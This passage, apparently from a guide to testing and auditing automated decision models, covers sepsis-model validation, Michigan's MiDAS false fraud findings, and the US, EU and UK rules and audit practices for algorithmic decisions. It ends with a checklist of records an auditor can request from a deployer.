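Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested a model before anyone relied on it. At Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in Massachusetts, the model's second version scored every adult patient every 15 minutes for more than five months, and no clinician saw the scores. The AUROC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis the researchers used. They also calculated it for each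 week and found no drift. Any deployer can run a new model on live inputs without using its outputs before letting it act.

In August 2025, four years after the outside test, Epic reported that more than 100 health care organisations still used the original model and 95 had the new version.

### Michigan's automated fraud findings

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using a system called MiDAS to detect and punish benefit fraud. MiDAS followed fixed if-then rules rather than using a machine learning model. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class* describes these rules in detail. MiDAS compared claims with employers' wage reports, sent a questionnaire to anyone whose records didn't match, decided whether the person had committed fraud, and collected the money from tax refunds and wages.

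Much of the harm came from how the system handled missing information. Many employers reported only a total for a whole quarter, and MiDAS spread it evenly over 13 weeks. Someone who earned $2,600 in January, then lost the job and claimed benefits, would appear to have earned $200 a week while claiming. If a questionnaire went unanswered for 10 or 14 days, the system also treated that as proof of intentional fraud, which carried a penalty of up to four times the overpayment. A parser makes the same error when it turns an unreadable reply into a label.

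Many people never saw the questionnaire. MiDAS checked claims going back six years and sent its messages to old addresses and to online accounts that people no longer used. When mail came back as undeliverable, the system kept sending mail to the same addresses. According to the Michigan Supreme Court in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022), one claimant, Teddy Broe, had stopped looking at his account because he was no longer receiving benefits. The agency assessed more than $8,000 against him and took his tax refunds, then reversed its decision and repaid him.

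The agency later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed. State of Michigan's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) reports that the agency reversed 85% of the 40,195 that the computer had resolved. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) covered an earlier review of only some of the cases, which produced the better-known figure of 93%. According to the agency, in most cases people had received too much money but had not intended to commit fraud, so a reversal did not always mean that the person had been entitled to the money.

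Appeals gave very little warning. Only 4,955 cases, about 7% of the total, went through an appeal, partly because many people learned of the finding after the 30-day deadline. But an investigator could easily have found errors this common by rechecking 20 random computer findings in the first month, since about 17 of them would have been wrong.

Findings were reversed less often when staff were involved, but many were still wrong. The agency reversed 44% of the findings in the other 22,589 cases, which the computer opened and an investigator then worked on. The two groups contained different kinds of cases, so the gap between 85% and 44% doesn't measure how much the investigators helped. The staff who decided cases also used the same logic trees as the computer, and a person who applies the same rules to the same data will usually reach the same answer. State of Michigan's *Unemployment Insurance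 Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), published partway through the review of cases with staff involvement, attributed 72% of the reversals to wages averaged over a quarter.

The agency turned off the automatic fraud findings in August 2015, four months after claimants sued. It began to refund more than $20.8 million after the review. Carr (2024) reports in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* that a court approved a further $20 million for about 3,000 people in January 2024. Carr adds that by then some of the wrongly accused had lost their homes and were still failing credit checks.

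## Who must test these models and who audits them

Most of the tests described so far are voluntary. A few laws require similar tests when software helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a benefit, but hardly any do when it filters spam or routes complaints. Several organisations may also share the work of building and running one model, and each can easily assume that another has tested it.

### Responsibility along the chain

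Suppose an employer buys software that shortlists job applicants. The vendor built it on a decision model from a public hub, and a start-up made that model by fine-tuning one of Alibaba's small Qwen models.

| Organisation | What it knows | What it can test | How it limits its responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base-model developer | The original training data | General weaknesses, such as poor results in some languages | A licence without warranty, or a usage policy |
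| Fine-tuner | The added data and settings | Calibration, and bias compared with the base model | Usually the same licence |
| Hosting hub | Who uploaded what | Malicious code and missing model cards | Terms that make the uploader responsible |
| Software vendor | The prompt, the default threshold and many customers' use | Error rates across customers | A contract that leaves the decision to the customer |
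| Deployer | The real applicants and what happened to them | Errors on its own decisions | Reliance on the vendor's assurances |

None of the five can do all the testing alone. Distinguishing a 5% rate of wrongly rejected applicants from a 10% rate takes records of about 430 qualified applicants per group. An employer with 100 qualified applicants a year, split evenly between two groups, would need more than eight years to collect that many. A vendor with 100 such customers could collect them in about a month, if its contracts let it use their records.

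The disclaimers start with the model's developer. Alibaba releases most of its small Qwen models under the Apache 2.0 licence, which offers them "as is". Hugging Face scans uploads for malicious code, but it doesn't check whether a model can do its stated task, such as classifying sentiment.

Vendors of hosted models rely more on usage policies. OpenAI's policy, as revised in October 2025, forbids customers to automate high-stakes decisions in areas such as employment, housing and credit without human review, and Google's has a similar ban. Vendors can't easily tell whether customers comply. When a customer uses a model to screen job applicants, for example, the vendor receives a CV and a question but can't see whether a recruiter reads the answer. In practice, these bans mostly determine who is to blame after something goes wrong.

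The EU's AI Act gives most of the testing duties to a system's provider, the organisation that puts it on the market. A deployer that turns a general tool into a "high-risk" one, for instance by using a message-routing product to rank job applicants, becomes the provider of the new system. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, then requires the original provider to hand over technical documentation, describe known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. The original provider owes none of this if it has clearly specified that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one. Such a disclaimer in a vendor's terms can therefore leave an employer responsible for the provider's duties without the vendor's documentation.

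The software vendor in the example is better off if it sells the shortlisting tool as a high-risk system from the start. Its suppliers must then agree in writing what information and access they will provide, and can be fined if they don't. But suppliers of free, open-source components other than general-purpose models are exempt, so the developer of a small open classifier has no such duty to the vendor.

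### Why frontier rules miss small models

Laws on frontier models mostly pick out their targets by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. For a typical language model this is roughly

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training text. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" above 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models above 10²⁶ and puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

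| Example | Parameters | Training tokens | Operations | Share of EU threshold | Share of California threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 100 million | 100 billion | 6 × 10¹⁹ | 0.0006% | 0.00006% |
| Small generative model | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ | 7% | 0.7% |
| Small model with an unusually large training set | 10 billion | 36 trillion | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | 22% | 2.2% |

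A model with ten billion parameters would need about 167 trillion training tokens to reach the EU threshold. It is harder to tell whether hosted models such as GPT-6 Luna reach it, because their makers don't publish the training compute.

The thresholds suit their purpose of identifying models that could cause a catastrophe. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A filter that wrongly hides 9,900 listings a day won't meet that definition no matter how long it runs.

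The EU also has a lower tier, which sets no limit on errors. Under European Commission guidelines from July 2025, a model trained with more than 10²³ operations generally counts as general-purpose if it can generate text or images. Many small generative models qualify. Their developers must publish a summary of the training data, like the one AIAL scored for Luna's predecessor. Most must also document the model for companies that build on it, though open-source developers are exempt from much of this.

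Fine-tuners rarely fall into even the lower tier. The guidelines treat a fine-tuner as the provider of a new general-purpose model only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the 8-billion-parameter model in the table, that threshold is 2.4 × 10²³ operations. Fine-tuning the model on ten million tokens takes about 4.8 × 10¹⁷, half a million times less.

New American laws follow the same pattern. California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier AI laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). In Congress, the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act were all pending on 4 December 2026. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), each would have a new regulator in the Commerce Department evaluate advanced models and would let the government block dangerous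 ones. An earlier version of the FRONTIER Act required independent audits, but one of its sponsors said it focused on only a "handful of companies" (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

Outside audits of frontier models may begin before any of these bills pass. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors, but the makers of small classifiers have no such deadline.

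### Rules that depend on the use

Other laws apply based on what a system decides, regardless of its size. They can cover a logistic regression with 15 inputs and don't cover a much larger model that sorts holiday photographs.

| Rule | Main date | Decisions covered | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | 2 December 2027 | Jobs, education, credit, public benefits, policing and others | Required, against limits set in advance |
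| EU data protection law (GDPR) | Since 2018 | Fully automated decisions with serious effects | Not specified, though an impact assessment is often compulsory |
| UK data protection law | Amended by a 2025 Act | The same kind of decision, with fewer restrictions | Not specified |
| California privacy rules | 1 January 2027 | Jobs, credit, housing, education and health care | Risk assessment, and a reason to test hiring tools |
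| California employment rules | Since 1 October 2025 | Hiring and other employment decisions | Voluntary, but relevant in court |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | 1 January 2027 | Jobs, credit, housing, insurance, benefits and others | None required |

The AI Act comes closest to requiring the work this reference describes. Providers of high-risk systems must test them against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" chosen beforehand, state their accuracy in the instructions, keep logs and design the systems so that people can oversee them. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the July amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone uses that National Law Review lists, including employment, education and credit assessment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

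Outside auditors are rarely involved. For nearly all the stand-alone uses, the provider checks its own system and declares that it complies. Biometric systems, such as remote facial recognition, are the main exception.

The new date can also give an old, untested model a legal advantage over a better one that replaces it. A private employer that installs screening software before December 2027 is exempt from the high-risk duties until someone significantly changes the software's design. Public authorities must comply by August 2030, even for systems they never change.

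The amendment helps with one problem in testing for bias, the lack of data on ethnicity, health and other sensitive attributes. Deployers and providers of any AI system may now process such data to find and correct serious bias, if no other data will do and they delete it afterwards. They are not allowed to share it with anyone else, so an outside auditor would still need an arrangement like the one in Amsterdam, where the city ran the journalists' tests and returned only totals.

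Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already restricts decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Such decisions must be based on a contract, a law or explicit consent, and the person can usually ask for a human to intervene. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself such a decision if lenders rely on it heavily. A company that sells scores therefore can't always avoid Article 22 by saying that its customer makes the decision.

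The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened the British version of the EU's rules on automated decisions. Organisations can now automate most significant decisions, provided they tell people and let them contest the result with a human reviewer. Decisions based on sensitive data, such as health records, are still more restricted. Neither the EU nor the UK rules set a maximum error rate, and the right to contest a decision is of little use to someone who doesn't know a machine made it.

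California's privacy rules give businesses until 1 January 2027 to offer notice and, in most cases, an opt-out or a human appeal when software largely replaces human judgement in a significant decision. An employer can skip the opt-out for a hiring tool that works for its purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. Both conditions would be hard to show without tests. Separate employment rules make evidence of bias testing, or the lack of it, relevant to discrimination claims. This may be a better incentive to test well than a filing requirement, because a court can ask how good and how recent the tests were.

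Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have required impact assessments, but the state repealed it before it took effect, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), relies on disclosure instead. Developers must tell deployers about intended uses, known limitations and material updates, including changes to a model's parameters or default settings. Deployers must tell people when an automated system influences an important decision, explain an adverse outcome within 30 days, and offer human review where commercially reasonable. Both must keep records for three years.

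The new law does not require any testing. Developers must disclose "known" limitations, so a developer that never looks for limitations has little to disclose. The duty to report updates is more useful, because deployers can use those reports to decide when to retest.

Under the new law, if a decision breaks Colorado's discrimination laws, a court also divides fault between the developer and the deployer according to their share in the violation. A contract generally can't shift the cost of one party's own violation to the other. But a developer isn't liable for a use it didn't intend, document or market, so usage policies affect liability too. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work needs 0.4 of a full-time post.

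Lawyers disagree slightly about whether the start date is firm. Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026) says it depends on the attorney general finishing the detailed rules by then. The statute requires the attorney general to finish the rules by that date, but the start date doesn't depend on them. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) mentions a more serious possibility, that a pending lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay the law.

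The most common uses of small models fall outside most of these rules. Colorado excludes content moderation, spam filtering, fraud prevention and customer service triage. The AI Act's high-risk list does not include ordinary content moderation, and its entry on credit scoring exempts fraud detection. Excluding spam filters makes sense because their mistakes usually do little harm, but excluding fraud filters is harder to justify because they can leave a person unable to pay the rent.

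### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144 was one of the first laws in the world to require an independent bias audit of algorithmic systems, according to Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection*. N'dure's *NYC Local Law 144* explains that employers using automated tools to assess candidates in the city must have an audit every year, publish a summary and give candidates at least ten business days' notice. The city has enforced the law since July 2023.

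The audit is mostly arithmetic. For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor calculates the ratios of selection rates used in the four-fifths rule. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median. The auditor compares groups by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, and may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

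The law sets no passing score. It doesn't require the audit to measure whether the tool picks good candidates or how many qualified people it rejects, or to cover age or disability. An employer that has never used a tool can also rely on an audit based on other employers' applicants, so a warehouse operator might publish an audit that mostly covers applicants for office jobs.

In 2024, Wright and colleagues reported that 155 student investigators had searched the websites of 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The 95% of employers with no published audit didn't necessarily break the law, because an employer needs an audit only if its tool replaces or substantially assists human judgement, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool does. Outsiders therefore can't tell an employer that ignored the law from one that has no such tool, a situation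 the researchers called "null compliance".

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law, Local Law 144, "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the city agency reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found 17 possible violations in the same group. The agency struggled most when employers disclosed neither their use of AI nor an audit, says 100 Percent Bronx (2025), a local site that reposted the Comptroller's announcement. The agency agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

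An employer that doesn't expect to be checked has little reason to pay an auditor to avoid a first fine of $500, though later fines are higher and every day can count as a new violation. New York's experience is therefore better evidence about enforcement than about auditing. Requiring every large employer to publish a statement, even if it is only "we use no such tool", would at least make a missing statement a violation that anyone could spot.

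### Platform audits and decision records in the EU

The EU's Digital Services Act covers the content moderation that other laws leave out. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU face the strictest rules and must pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor must not have sold them related services in the previous 12 months, and may not work for them for more than ten years in a row or accept a fee that depends on the result. If the auditor's opinion isn't fully positive, the company has a month to say what it will do about the recommendations.

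These audits examine whether a platform met its legal duties, including the duty to report on its classifiers. Platforms that moderate content automatically must publish indicators of accuracy and a possible rate of error, and the largest must break the accuracy figures down by official EU language. An auditor can confirm that a platform published an error rate, but the law sets no maximum. Some platforms have estimated the error rate from successful appeals, which provide almost no information about missed violations.

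Platforms must also explain each removal to the user affected and say whether software made the decision. All but the smallest send these explanations to a public database. If the invented marketplace operated in the EU, its filter's removals would require 19,400 explanations a day, or about seven million a year. There would be no explanations for the 500 violations the filter misses each day, because the platform takes no action on them.

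The database is only as accurate as the platforms' own entries. Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci examined 353 million records that eight large social media companies submitted in its first 100 days. Many were inconsistent, and X's were the most inconsistent. The records don't include the removed posts, so nobody can use them to calculate a false positive rate.

The rule on appeals is a more practical protection. A platform can't decide a user's complaint solely by automated means, so the marketplace has to employ someone who can read a seller's appeal.

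### The UK's transparency records

The UK asks public bodies to describe their algorithms in a public register. The UK government announced that central government organisations must publish a record for any tool that deals directly with citizens or significantly influences decisions about people, with narrow exemptions such as national security. The government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* encourages but does not require other public bodies to do the same, and it lets organisations withhold details that would help people cheat the system.

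In October 2026 the Disclosure and Barring Service, which decides who is barred from working with children or vulnerable adults, published a record of an AI tool that summarises the evidence against people it may bar. *An AI Now Reads the Referrals That Decide Who Works With Children* (Illingworth, 2026) quotes the record at length. The tool combines a 120-billion-parameter language model that writes the text, a 12-billion-parameter model that captions images, and a third model that searches the documents. The summary appears when a caseworker first opens a file. The record is a good example of what such documents reveal, although the system is not very small and does not run unattended, since caseworkers still make every decision.

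The record puts the volume at about 1,200 cases a month for some 16 caseworkers. The service tried the tool on invented data and 15 redacted cases, then on roughly 140 real ones. The record lists over-reliance on the summaries as a risk and proposes training, guidance, compulsory review of the source documents and quality checks. It gives no figure for how often the summaries are wrong.

Even if all 140 cases had passed, the true rate of faulty summaries could still be about 2%, or 26 cases a month, by the rule of three. Illingworth's main concern is omission. The automated checks compare the summary with the passages that the search model retrieved, so a summary can pass every check and still leave out a page the search model missed. The service could measure this by having caseworkers read a few hundred complete files without the summary and then list what the summary omitted.

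Still, the record gave an outsider enough detail to find the gap in the testing. Other tools never appear in the register. According to *AI in Asylum Decisions* (2026), a report by the campaign group Open Rights Group, neither of two AI tools that the Home Office uses in asylum cases was listed there, although one had been in full use since July 2025.

New York City also relies on its public agencies to report their own algorithmic tools, which it publishes in a yearly list. The March 2026 edition documented a record number. But a later state audit criticised the city for relying on agencies to declare what they use, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). The longer list is welcome, but it can't show which tools agencies left out.

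### What outside researchers can and can't see

Much of the evidence on decision models comes from people who bought access like any other customer and sent the models questions, which required nobody's permission. Prices are low enough that almost any critic can afford to do this.

These researchers test the model, not the pipeline. They don't know what question the deployer asks, what threshold it uses or what happens when the model fails to answer, and they have to guess what real inputs look like. Havinga showed that Jev's answers to his questions about loans shifted slightly with a person's gender, but no outsider can tell from this how many loans a given bank refused. The bank may ask a different question or send every close case to a person.

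Testing a pipeline from outside is much harder. To compare the marketplace's false positive rates for two groups, a researcher might have to post thousands of harmless fake listings. The marketplace would probably mistake them for spam and close the accounts. A US federal court ruled in *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020) that breaking a website's terms to study discrimination isn't a crime under the main federal hacking law, but the ruling doesn't require websites to allow it.

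In the EU, approved researchers who study risks to society as a whole have been able to apply for internal data from the largest platforms since October 2025. Researchers already had a right of access to public posts, and in December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing that access.

Freedom-of-information requests can produce documents that are not available through any interface. mySociety's *How access to information can help us understand AI decision making* presents three researchers, including one from Lighthouse Reports, who used these requests to examine government algorithms. But the requests work only on public bodies, and an agency can refuse to release the details.

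### Internal, commissioned and independent audits

| Type of audit | Access | Independence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal, by the deployer's own staff | Everything | Low | Staff time |
| Commissioned, by a firm the deployer pays | Whatever the contract allows | Moderate, since the client can choose another firm next year | Highest for the deployer |
| Independent, with legal powers | Whatever the law lets the auditor demand | High | Mostly public money |
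| Independent, without legal powers | A public interface, released documents or voluntary cooperation | High | Often low, but slow |

Internal audits find real problems when someone wants to find them. The UK's welfare department analysed the fairness of a model that flags claims for advance payments. It found statistically significant disparities by age, reported illness, nationality and whether the claimant lived with a partner, according to *Good decision making*, an article in the barristers' magazine *Counsel*. Amsterdam's staff also found the bias in their own model. The weakness of an internal audit is that the audited organisation decides whether to publish the result and whether to act on it.

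A commissioned auditor follows a method and signs its findings, but it examines only the question its client sets. If an employer hires a firm just to calculate selection ratios, which compare how often a hiring tool selects candidates from different groups, the audit could miss that the tool rejects half of the qualified candidates in every group.

Auditors with legal powers are the hardest to mislead, but there are few of them. The State Comptroller's staff found 17 times as many possible violations as the city did, apparently by examining the same companies more closely. The University of Michigan's test of Epic's sepsis model doesn't fit any row of the table, because the university had full access to the records and was independent of the vendor. Other deployers with a research department could run similar tests, and vendors' contracts should not forbid them to publish the results.

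### Objections to mandatory audits

Small companies' first objection is cost, and a full independent audit of every spam filter would waste money. Deployers can measure their own errors cheaply, so the law could require that for most consequential uses and reserve outside audits for those where a mistake causes someone to lose a job, a home or a benefit.

Audits can also give false comfort, as New York's selection ratios may. This is a reason to ask for false positives and false negatives by group, with the size of each sample. A narrow audit may still be better than none, but auditors should state on the first page what they left out.

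Companies worry that publishing results will expose trade secrets, teach people how to evade a filter and invite lawsuits. The first two concerns apply much more to prompts and thresholds than to error rates, and an auditor can see prompts and thresholds without publishing them. The fear of lawsuits is more realistic, because a company that finds and publishes a disparity gives its opponents evidence that it could have avoided creating by not testing. California's approach partly addresses this by letting a lack of testing count against an employer too.

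A yearly audit may also describe a model that the deployer has since changed or replaced. The auditor can tie its opinion to an exact version and check whether the deployer retests after each change. The finding about retesting stays useful for longer, because the deployer's habits change more slowly than its model.

The most difficult objection is that duties on software alone may push organisations back to people whom nobody audits. When Amsterdam dropped its model, it returned to caseworkers who had measured biases of their own. Organisations can address this by measuring the human process in the same way, on the same cases, as Amsterdam did, and comparing the two before choosing. Few laws require this, and it would be unpopular with the people being measured.

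On balance, there is a strong case for requiring error measurement in consequential uses. The case for requiring outside audits depends on whether anyone will enforce the requirement. New York's audit requirement has achieved little because the regulator can't find out who it applies to.

### What an auditor should ask a deployer for

1. A list of every automated decision, including those the deployer thinks the law doesn't cover. Compare it with the bills from AI vendors, since a model that someone pays for but nobody listed is a finding in itself.
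2. The written error limits and the date on which someone approved them. Limits that are newer than the test results may have been chosen to fit.
3. The contract, usage policy and documentation from each supplier. Check whether any of them forbids the present use, and whether the vendor must announce updates.
4. A log of every change to the model, prompt, threshold and serving program, with the retest that followed.
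5. The test results item by item, with each score, label and group. A summary doesn't allow the auditor to recalculate anything.
6. The complete decision log for a recent month, from which the auditor draws its own random sample of both flagged and passed items. The deployer shouldn't choose them.
7. Error rates by group and an explanation of how the deployer knows the groups. If the personal records can't leave the building, the auditor can write the code and watch the deployer run it.
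8. All appeals and complaints, including those rejected because they came too late.
9. Counts of fallback answers, missed canary items and alarms, with the dates on which the monitoring itself was out of order.
10. For cases that go to people, the time spent on each and the share of the model's decisions that reviewers overturn.
11. Tests that the model failed, and who decided to use it anyway.
12. The name of the person who can switch the model off, and the last date on which that person practised doing so.
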